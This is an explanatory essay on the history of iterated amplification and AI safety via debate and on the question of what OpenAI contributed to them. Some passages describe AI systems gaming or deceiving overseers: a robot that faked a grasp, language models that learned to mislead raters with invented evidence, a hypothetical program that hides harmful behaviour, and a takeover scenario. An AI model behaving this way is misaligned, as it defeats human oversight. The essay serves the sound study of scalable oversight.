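# Iterated amplification and AI safety via debate before, during and after OpenAI

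## The problem, the people and the question of what a host contributes

Iterated amplification and AI safety via debate are proposals for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its human supervisor cannot judge unaided. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of a model. Developers then train the model to match those answers and repeat the process with the improved model. In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, and each earns reward for winning. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, set out amplification in blog essays before he joined the AI company OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving devised debate while working there and published it in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei.

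All three have since left OpenAI, and work on the two proposals has continued at DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and some smaller groups. One of the two ideas is older than its author's job at OpenAI, so it would be hasty to credit the laboratory with both just because they appeared under its name. How much did each host, meaning the organisation that employed the researchers at the time, shape the proposals beyond giving those researchers a place to work?

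### Where human ratings stop helping

Both proposals extend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Anyone can recognise a backflip, for example, but it is hard to define one in code. Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray reported in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a definition for a simulated robot, and that the resulting backflip was clumsier than the one they got from human feedback.

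Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply the goal instead. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives a score to each moment of behaviour, and if R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

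$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn behavior that scores highly, and the person keeps comparing new clips as it improves. Learning the backflip took about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of human time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

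That formula refers only to what a person picked, not to whether the backflip was good, and the difference showed up in the first round of experiments. A robot that had to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved that problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth. But this fix depended on the researchers knowing what a real grasp looks like and being able to tell that the robot's wasn't one.

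OpenAI later applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compare two summaries of a passage, and their choices train the reward model. Developers still often tune models with RLHF, or with a variant in which another AI gives the feedback, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. The human version assumes that people can supervise reliably. One reason to doubt this, according to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), is that experts specialise ever more narrowly as tasks get harder.

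In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave 35 recruits three minutes to rate each answer from a small language model. The recruits saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), two possible answers, and the model's choice between them with an argument for it. They had to decide whether the model had chosen correctly. The answers came from the same model before and after RLHF, and people without a time limit had already settled which ones were right.

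The raters misjudged 42.9% of the outputs before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. Their approval rate rose by 6 percentage points while the model's accuracy barely changed, and they accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false claims. These figures come from training with a reward model fitted to human verdicts on the same kind of question. With a more general reward model, fitted to the preferences of users of a public chatbot site, the error rate rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%.

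The same thing happened with computer programs. The error rate of ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In that experiment, though, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest available tests, which approximated the checks their raters tended to make.

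A rating is informative only to the extent that the rater approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Developers can't average out raters' mistakes by collecting more ratings, because the mistakes aren't random. Training pushes the model toward whatever wins approval, including the errors that raters are worst at catching.

The study shows how ratings go wrong, but it doesn't establish a limit on human judgment. The models were small and the time limits tight, and the untimed readers who set the reference answers managed the reading task well enough. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described a harder case, in which extra time wouldn't help. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument its overseer can't follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything she doesn't understand and give up much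 of what the AI could do for her.

Irving was still working on this problem in 2026, when he co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper distinguishes two kinds of task that lack clear criteria for success. In the first, people can judge correctly without being able to explain how, as when they say whether a photograph contains a bus. In the second, such as judging what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future system, human judgment is systematically flawed, so approval doesn't indicate correctness. Judging a backflip is a task of the first kind, while amplification and debate are meant for the second. Both keep a person's judgment as the source of the training signal and try to strengthen it. Amplification gives the person assistants, and debate sets a critic against each argument.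 Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols, including debate, are good enough yet for automated safety research.

### Who worked where

| Person | Host | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley (PhD) | student by May 2015; doctorate in 2017 |
| | OpenAI, as an intern | from about late May 2016 |
| | OpenAI, full-time | January 2017 to 2021 |
| | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded | there by December 2021 |
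| | US AI Safety Institute, later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | after the Alignment Research Center; still an adviser in September 2026 |
| | OpenAI Foundation, as a board member | from September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | before OpenAI |
| | OpenAI | there when he devised debate, published in 2018 |
| | DeepMind | after OpenAI |
| | UK AI Security Institute | there by May 2026 |
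| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | before July 2016 |
| | OpenAI | from July 2016 |
| | Anthropic | after OpenAI |

Amodei's start date comes from *Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki, and is consistent with the August 2016 *Team update*, in which OpenAI welcomed him from Google Brain. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) describes Christiano as a doctoral student in Berkeley's theory of computing group. Filan interviewed him for the AXRP podcast in December 2021 and introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had finished his doctorate in 2017 and gone on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano gives the same sequence on his own website, followed by the government post. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI by joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He is a non-voting observer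 on the company's own board.

### When Christiano's connection with OpenAI began

His time at OpenAI is usually dated from 2017. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* and the Foundation's announcement both give 2017 to 2021. Those dates are right for his employment, but they leave out most of a year.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, welcomed Christiano to OpenAI in *Team update*, describing him as a PhD student at Berkeley but not as an intern. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, which lists OpenAI's appearances on the forum Hacker News, has two items from 2016 titled "OpenAI Team Update", dated 25 May and 16 August. Amodei's welcome is in the August notice, so Christiano's is almost certainly in the one from May.

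The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) reported in its June newsletter that he had joined OpenAI "as an intern". A later OpenAI notice, also titled *Team update*, lists him among seven former interns who had joined full-time, and the *Timeline of OpenAI* dates the move to January 2017.

Christiano had no position at OpenAI when he wrote the amplification essays he published before late May 2016, and he wrote those from January 2017 onwards as an employee. His position in the seven months between is less clear, so essays from that period aren't clean evidence for either side. MIRI's newsletter mentions the internship alongside four new posts by him on AI alignment, including "The Reward Engineering Problem" and "Efficient and Safely Scalable". A few weeks at OpenAI can't have shaped those posts much, but they appeared right around the start of that period.

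Christiano's other work that year suggests that the internship wasn't an amplification project. In October he was first author of a robotics paper whose eight authors all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, worked out how to make a controller built in simulation work on a physical robot. His oversight research had a separate backer. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, still describes him as a Berkeley student that September and lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". According to the project summary, autonomous systems could be dangerous if they pursue the wrong goal, and human control of AI becomes more limiting and more expensive as the AI becomes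 more capable.

Christiano wrote his early essays before he worked at OpenAI, but he already knew people who started it. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman counts Christiano among his smartest friends from college and puts him and Amodei on the list for the Menlo Park dinner that led to OpenAI. Brockman elsewhere dates that dinner to August 2015, about four months before OpenAI's public launch.

### Four things a host can supply

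"OpenAI contributed to debate" could mean several things, each of which needs separate evidence. A host might supply the idea. It might give the idea its form, for example by turning a thought experiment into an algorithm that someone can run. It might supply the means to test the idea, which in this field are mostly computing power, models and paid human judges. Or it might supply other researchers who argue with the idea and join in the work.

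RLHF is a useful test case for these distinctions because Christiano and colleagues clearly credited the earlier work they drew on. The idea came from outside. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking people for comparisons closely follows Wilson and others, also from 2012. The form was largely new. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs on small problems, while the 2017 team used clips of a second or two, deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The means included contractors who compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips for each task, and OpenAI's own Gym software for running the environments. The company came from two hosts, with three of the six authors at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. OpenAI's strongest claim is therefore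 to have contributed the means and part of the form.

One way to test what a host contributed to amplification or debate is to compare the proposal just before and just after its researchers moved there. If the proposal stayed the same, the new host contributed at most resources and colleagues. If it changed, the second question is whether the change required something the new host had and the old one lacked, such as large models to train or a budget for human judges. If not, the change could have happened anywhere.

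This method is weak in some respects. People improve their own ideas over time, wherever they work. Researchers also choose their hosts, so someone who already wants to run experiments will go where experiments are possible, and the host will then seem to have caused a change the researcher had already decided on. A partial check is to look at people who worked on the same proposal elsewhere in the same years, as some did with amplification at Ought, a research nonprofit on whose board Christiano sat. If Ought's version changed in the same way as OpenAI's, OpenAI isn't a good explanation for the change.

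OpenAI's initial contribution to debate is harder to judge, because Irving devised the method there and there is no earlier version from another host to compare it with. The closest is Christiano's earlier writing on amplification. The later moves are more informative, because Irving took debate to DeepMind and then into government, while Amodei and Christiano each went elsewhere. Whatever stayed the same after that can't be explained by the three working together at OpenAI, as they did in 2018.

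## Amplification as Christiano described it before OpenAI

Four of the five main posts in which Christiano developed amplification came out before his internship at OpenAI. He wrote about approval-directed agents in 2014, and about HCH, ALBA and informed oversight between 29 January and 1 March 2016. The fifth, about capability amplification, came out on 2 October 2016, after the internship had begun.

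### Approval instead of goals

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed behaviour as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. Most people writing about AI safety at the time assumed that powerful systems would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals acceptable. In Christiano's proposal, an AI agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh, the overseer, would rate each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

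The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh. If he plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh considers good, and those may lose. But Christiano expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur gets sloppy, and Hugh can notice and fix it, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from its user. Arthur can also change his own design, or even his overseer, whenever Hugh would approve, so an early mistake needn't be permanent.

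Hugh has to rate actions carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by using ratings between 0 and 1. If he would rate turning back 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, Arthur turns back.

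A harder problem is that Hugh will sometimes rate a bad action highly because he doesn't understand it. An agent that maximises ratings may find those actions, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues observed in language models ten years later. Christiano's first answer was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would endorse running it, and Hugh wouldn't endorse a search for his own blind spots. One commenter objected that Hugh would then just make the same errors when judging the internal steps.

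The other answer is to make Hugh smarter than whatever process comes up with the actions. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and scaling up both in parallel. He thought this would work as long as each overseer could recognise a real improvement and would approve of handing over to it. He still needed a precise description of the smarter overseer.

### HCH, the idealised overseer

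On 29 January 2016, Christiano described a thought experiment in which Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and credited the suggestion of a recursive acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

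If H(q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

Nobody can run this, because the consultations never stop. But versions that stop are easy to define. HCH₀ is Hugh working alone, and HCHₙ₊₁ is Hugh with HCHₙ to consult. Each step adds a layer to the tree of helpers.

Christiano also defined versions that a real system could implement. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same system, so it never has to predict the infinite tree all at once. Another uses a reinforcement learner, which looks for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting the learner. A third uses a prediction market. Christiano wanted these systems to be as capable as the learner or predictor inside them and to stay faithful to the person's considered judgment.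 He thought the reinforcement learning version could probably achieve the first aim and the other two probably couldn't. He also thought the two aims were in tension, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system safer but less capable.

He later used the same name for something more powerful. Alex Zhu explained the difference in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In weak HCH, the version above, a copy of Hugh can only ask questions, answer them and break them into parts. In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. This lets them carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer could, whereas the tree shape limits weak HCH.

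The difference matters most for work that depends on accumulated knowledge. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, it's hard to see how a tree of Hughs could design a rocket. With a shared memory, the copies could build up the knowledge together, each working somewhat like an ant in a colony, without understanding the whole. Zhu admitted being confused about the details. By 2018 Christiano meant strong HCH when he wrote "HCH", but most of his readers still thought he meant weak HCH.

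### ALBA, the training loop

On 23 February 2016, Christiano published ALBA, his proposal for training an agent with this recursive structure one layer at a time, in a four-step loop.

1. **Start.** A person, H, trains a weak agent A₀, for example by showing it what to do or by rating its actions.
2. **Amplify.** H works with many copies of the current agent Aₙ and takes longer over each decision. This combined system, Bₙ, is slow and expensive, but it should decide better than Aₙ does.
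3. **Distil.** Developers train a fast new agent, Aₙ₊₁. It learns to imitate Bₙ's decisions, and Bₙ also scores its actions so that reinforcement learning can improve them.
4. **Repeat.** Aₙ₊₁ takes the place of Aₙ, and the loop returns to step 2.

A later critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, compresses this into one line:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

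Christiano relied more on Bₙ's scores than on imitation to train the new agent. Zhu called it a common misconception that distillation is pure imitation. Imitation helps the new agent get started, but it would lose small details in every round, and after a hundred rounds the losses could add up. Because Bₙ takes a lot of resources to run, it would thoroughly evaluate only some of the new agent's actions, and the agent would have to learn from that sample. The agent also tries to earn only its next score, not the sum of all future ones, so any long-term planning has to come from Bₙ, which considers an action's consequences when scoring it.

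The argument for safety is an induction. Christiano said on AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose Aₙ is aligned. Bₙ consists of a person and several copies of Aₙ, so it is aligned too if nothing goes wrong when they work together. Bₙ then trains Aₙ₊₁, which is more capable than Aₙ but much less capable than Bₙ. Zhu described each round as two steps forward and one step back. The overseer therefore remains more capable than the agent it judges, unlike a lone human rater, whom the model can surpass. If Bₙ can recognise bad behaviour, and training reliably instils what Bₙ rewards, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned and the next round can begin.

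Both of those conditions must hold in every round, as must the assumption that the helpers combine safely. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) listed robust learning among the "many problems to solve", along with ensuring that a person with an agent and extra time outperforms the agent alone while staying aligned.

### What four rounds buy

In the October 2016 post, Christiano illustrates an amplification step with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The agent doesn't know, so a person who has twenty seconds asks it three easier questions: how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The agent answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes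 that sugar is about six times more soluble. Distillation would then train a new agent to give that answer directly.

Harder questions need subquestions of their own. Suppose that every overseer asks exactly three, and that A₀ is a good imitation of a person answering alone. If Nₙ is the number of consultations in the tree that Aₙ approximates, then N₀ = 1 and

$$N_{n+1} = 1 + 3N_n$$

| Model | Tree it approximates | Consultations |
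|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| A₂ | 1 + 3 + 9 | 13 |
| A₃ | 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 | 40 |
| A₄ | 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 | 121 |

At twenty seconds each, 121 consultations would take a person about 40 minutes. A₄ answers in a single call. Nobody has to work through the whole tree to train it either, because each training answer for A₄ takes twenty seconds of a person's time and three calls to A₃, which stands in for the layers below. After ten rounds the tree would have 88,573 consultations, but a training answer would still take the same amount of a person's time and the same number of calls.

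This assumes that distillation loses nothing. If the agent gets each subquestion right 80% of the time, and the final answer needs all three to be right, then the person succeeds only 51% of the time (0.8³), and the next agent learns from those answers. Christiano proposed combining several unreliable answers into a more reliable one, which he called reliability amplification. For example, the person could ask each subquestion five times and use the majority answer. Each would then be right 94% of the time and all three 84% of the time, but this would take fifteen calls instead of three. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

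### Informed oversight

A week after ALBA, on 1 March 2016, Christiano took up a weak point in step 3. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may not know what the agent knows about its own action. Yudkowsky later gave the example of an AI that is asked for a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. The program solves the cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Anyone who judges the program by running it sees a solved cube and gives it full marks.

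Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. He thought the overseer needed some access to the agent's reasoning as well as greater intelligence. He suggested that one way to provide this access would be to train a second agent to explain the first one's actions. The two agents would share weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network, so that the explainer could access what the first agent had learned.

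Zhu compares the arrangement to a tax audit. The agent has to answer questions about why it acted as it did, in as much detail as the overseer wants. Thorough checks are expensive, so they happen at random, and the penalty for failing one is severe. If the overseer audits a fraction p of the actions, and an agent gains g by getting away with deception and loses f when caught, deception stops paying when

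$$pf > (1-p)g$$

With audits of 1% of actions, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain.

The calculation assumes that an audit always catches the deception, which nobody could promise. Zhu conceded that nothing guarantees an agent's explanations match its actual reasoning. The hope was that honest answers would be the easiest way to earn reward, since a false account tends to be hard to keep consistent under detailed questioning. In 2018, getting understandable descriptions of an AI's reasoning was still an open problem, and it was the part of the agenda Christiano was focusing on most.

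### Capability amplification

Christiano's *Capability amplification*, posted on 2 October 2016, deals with step 2. The task is to use a policy A, meaning any rule that turns inputs into outputs, to build a better policy A⁺. A⁺ may need vastly more resources to run than A. Christiano imagined that A takes a second to run and that the people building A⁺ have a day to call A as often as they like and use any other tools they have.

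He then asked how far such steps can go. He wrote A ⪰ B when we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to come up. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some other policy that is itself reachable from A. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from the trivial policy, which does nothing. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one at least as good as some policy in the upper group.

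In one of Christiano's examples of an obstruction, his brain contains a random rule that turns any string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The only way to learn the rule's result is to read him the string, one digit per second, and ask. If each amplification step lasts N seconds, nobody can learn the result for a string longer than N digits, no matter how many steps follow. Human values might present the same difficulty if it takes longer than a day to find out what someone really wants. Christiano didn't think this was serious, because an agent with only a basic grasp of what people want could still stay under their control and learn the rest later.

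Under some technical assumptions, repeating the amplification step produces a series of policies that converges to a limit, which Christiano called Ω and described as very similar to HCH. Amplification can never produce an agent that does something Ω can't. So if copies of a person can't find a way to do a task together, amplification can't produce an agent that does it.

Christiano himself raised a hard case, in which the person has never encountered calculus and works for only one day, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible for anyone to learn the theory in a day. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about it without any of them understanding it, and Christiano didn't claim to know how they could do this.

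In the post, Christiano considered capability amplification less tractable than his other problems. He thought it was unlikely to be a good direction for machine learning researchers and recommended it to people with a philosophical bent. He suggested experiments with people, in which copies of someone with an hour to think would try to solve problems too complicated for any one of them. Two years later, at OpenAI, he co-authored a paper on training experiments with amplification.

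### Yudkowsky's objection: aligned parts, misaligned whole

Yudkowsky had helped name HCH, but he didn't think the scheme would work. He wrote up his objections in March 2018, and MIRI (2018) posted them on 19 May with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky's first objection was to the claim that a team of aligned agents is itself aligned. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky held that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, and that, by the same reasoning, the person's values have no effect on the room's replies. If kind people carried out the individual steps of a computer program, their kindness wouldn't make the program kind, because none of them would know what the program was doing.

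He gave the example of agents who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day is over. He argued that a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, only by blindly operating some larger program that understands what they don't. In that case, the fact that each agent means well gives no assurance about the program.

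This is close to Christiano's own example of the relativity textbook, so he and Yudkowsky agreed about where the difficulty lies but disagreed about how bad it is. Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns a high rating. His plan was to build weak agents that don't do any harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He granted that a team of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if it does. He thought the dispute was about whether intellectual work can be decomposed safely, and that the way to settle it was to test simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

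Yudkowsky also rejected a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to reproduce what the search finds, and then uses the network in further searches. This is very similar to amplification and distillation, but AlphaGo can check whether it's improving because the rules of Go determine who won, while amplification has only the judgment it started with. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

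Yudkowsky's longest objection concerns distillation. He valued the idea that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. But a system able to copy a person exactly would already have to be extremely capable, and someone would have to make that system safe first. A rougher copy might be fine if it were just like Christiano but slightly less clever, but if people merely couldn't tell the difference, it could do harm in any way they can't detect, as the cube-solving program does. Christiano said he had never counted on perfect imitation. He was relying on informed oversight and techniques for making agents reliable in the worst case, and said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

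The two also discussed checking a million different predictors against each other to filter out dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that this would be far too slow if it required a million times as much computation, and added that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach unworkable.

Yudkowsky's first argument succeeds against the simple version of the induction, because aligned parts aren't enough to make the whole system aligned. Christiano's extra condition, that nothing in the system is optimising for something harmful, would fill the gap. But checking that it holds requires informed oversight, a problem he hadn't solved. The case for alignment surviving even one round was therefore conditional in 2018, as Christiano accepted. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

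### Armstrong's objection: aligned in which circumstances?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the induction had a well-defined property to preserve. He thought ALBA was good in practice, but that one can't say whether an agent is aligned without saying how capable it is.

Armstrong considered a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A person trains the first agent on something close to r, the amplified agent trains the next one, and in the best case every later agent also ends up with r. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer doesn't object because it has the same aim. The agent then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody had considered, where r no longer matches what people want. Armstrong asked when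 the agents had become misaligned. The problem appears with the last agent, but the flaw was already present in the first, and arguably in the person who trained it.

Christiano answered by changing the definition to ask whether an agent is trying its best to do what we want. A weak agent can meet this standard as well as a strong one. An agent doesn't meet it if it gives a successor values that people would clearly see as a threat to their interests. He added that a system trained on labelled examples is basically trying to do what he wants, although it may generalise catastrophically to situations it hasn't seen.

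Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano replied that bad generalisation can happen even when the reward function is correct, so it is part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable, and people can work on it separately. Armstrong disagreed, saying that ALBA is needlessly complicated if nothing is wrong with the reward function.

Another commenter thought Armstrong had misread the scheme. Each agent tries to earn only its next score, so it can plan only as well as its overseer can evaluate. In circumstances the overseer doesn't understand, we should expect the agent to be incompetent and therefore less likely to take over the world. This makes Armstrong's story less likely, provided the agent has learned to care only about the next score. But it also implies that ALBA can get beyond ordinary circumstances only if amplification extends the overseer's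 judgment that far, and the people who have to check this are still used to ordinary circumstances.

### What Christiano already had

Christiano had described the loop by February 2016, three months before the internship. He also already thought that a safe system has to keep up with its rivals, and in January 2016 he hoped that HCH-like systems would be as capable as the learners inside them. In his slides of January 2017, which he signed as a member of UC Berkeley, he developed this idea into the goal of finding, for whatever kind of AI turns out to work, an aligned equivalent that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the technology improves. Without one, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems would gain influence.

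He had also turned to reinforcement learning by then. In 2014 he doubted that a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects among them by their behavior could produce approval-directed agents. He later added a note saying he had changed his mind, and another saying he now thought he could work with systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The notes have no exact date, but both HCH and ALBA already allowed for a reinforcement learner, so he must have changed his mind before his time at OpenAI.

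Christiano published the code as *alba*, under the name paulfchristiano. The slides of January 2017 point to it, so it was public by the month he joined OpenAI full-time, but it may or may not predate the internship. He wrote it to specify exactly how the system would work, and warned that it had "deal-breaking problems" and wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with a powerful AI.

Most of the outside influences on this early work were people who wrote about AI risk. Yudkowsky suggested the form of the name and argued with Christiano at length about the substance. Christiano also related approval-direction to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, specifying what is good by describing how to find out. The Future of Life Institute funded the work on capability amplification.

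Christiano didn't have a system that learned anything. The code contains placeholders where the imitation and reinforcement learning should go. One version runs, but it only memorises a person's answers and asks the person again whenever the input is new. Christiano implied that users would struggle to get it to do anything.

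## Turning amplification into a training algorithm at OpenAI

In March 2017, two months into his full-time job at OpenAI, Christiano wrote that he was prioritizing a working implementation over the unsolved conceptual problems. He thought the work had reached a point where evidence about what works in practice would help, which he hadn't thought three years earlier.

In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published an implementation of amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They trained a neural network on five small computational puzzles, using a computer program in place of the human expert. In 2021 OpenAI applied part of the scheme to whole novels, with paid human judges.

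### An expert, an agent and an imitator

The 2018 algorithm uses an expert, H, and two neural networks. One network, X, answers questions and is the one developers keep after training. The other, H′, learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the answers. In the 2016 loop, a person helped produce every training answer, and a network may need millions of them. With H′, the expert works through far fewer questions, and H′ takes the expert's place for the rest.

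Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer.
2. H′ trains on the records of step 1 and learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions, also with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and final answers from step 3, so that it learns to get from one to the other in a single step.

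X starts out answering at random, so its replies are useless and H correctly answers only the questions it can handle alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. In their 2018 OpenAI blog post about the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, Christiano and Amodei describe this as a series of stages from small tasks to larger ones, but the stages aren't separate training runs. H′ also has to keep learning, because the answers it gets from X change as X improves.

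Each puzzle comes as a set of facts, such as a list of the connections in a network. X reads all of them, while H and H′ see only the small pieces they ask about. Christiano and his co-authors wanted the method to work on material too large for a person to take in, such as a hundred-page design document, so they didn't let their stand-in for the person see everything. H can ask certain basic questions about single facts and always gets the correct answer, but X has to answer H's other questions.

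| Task | What X has to work out | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle repeats up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | the value of one variable in a list of up to 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | the label attached to the group of connected points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
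| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

### One puzzle, two levels down

Permutation powering is the easiest of the five to follow. A permutation σ is a rule that moves each item to a new place, with no two items going to the same place. Suppose that one moves the numbers 1 to 8 like this:

$$1 \to 5 \to 2 \to 8 \to 3 \to 6 \to 4 \to 7 \to 1$$

The question is where 1 ends up after seven moves, or σ⁷(1). H can look up any single move, and for longer journeys it follows a rule that cuts the number of moves in half:

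$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find σ⁷(1), H applies σ³ twice and then σ once. H asks X for σ³(1), which is 8, and then for σ³(8), which is 4. H then looks up σ(4) and answers 7.

Each of those subquestions splits in the same way. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, σ³(1) takes three lookups, from 1 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 8. σ³(8) also takes three, from 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to 4.

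H can answer questions about three moves from lookups alone, and X learns to give those answers directly. H then answers a question about seven moves using two of X's answers and one lookup, so training never unfolds both levels for the same question. X learns to answer that question directly too, and the same step leads to 15, 31 and 63 moves. Even for 63 moves, H needs only two answers from X and one lookup, whereas following the moves one at a time would take 63 lookups.

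### Keeping errors from compounding

An answer about 63 moves depends on sixteen answers about three moves. If X got 1% of those wrong, with independent errors, and learned every later step perfectly, it would get about 15% of the 63-move questions wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of drop in accuracy during training. X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate at each level than X at the level below.

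Several features of the set-up limit the damage. Lookups are always correct, so H and H′ soon get nearly all of the simplest questions right. X continues to train on easy questions alongside hard ones, and each answer leaves the training data after about ten uses, which makes room for answers produced with a better X. The puzzles grow from size 8 to size 64, but only when X can reproduce at least 85% of the answers in its current training data.

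H′ consults an average of X's recent versions, taken over 1,000 batches of training, rather than the latest version, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. If the answers to subquestions contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of a guess. On the shortest-path task, H also checks that a proposed first step is next to the starting point.

The exact lookups probably matter most here, because everything X learns depends on the correct answers they provide at the bottom of the recursion. A person who splits up a question about economic policy has nothing comparable, since even the simplest subquestions may get wrong or debatable answers.

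### Results against ordinary supervised learning

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained a network on the correct answers with ordinary supervised learning. Amplification reached similar performance on all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed no more than 24,000 queries to H for any task. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ and X generated the answers.

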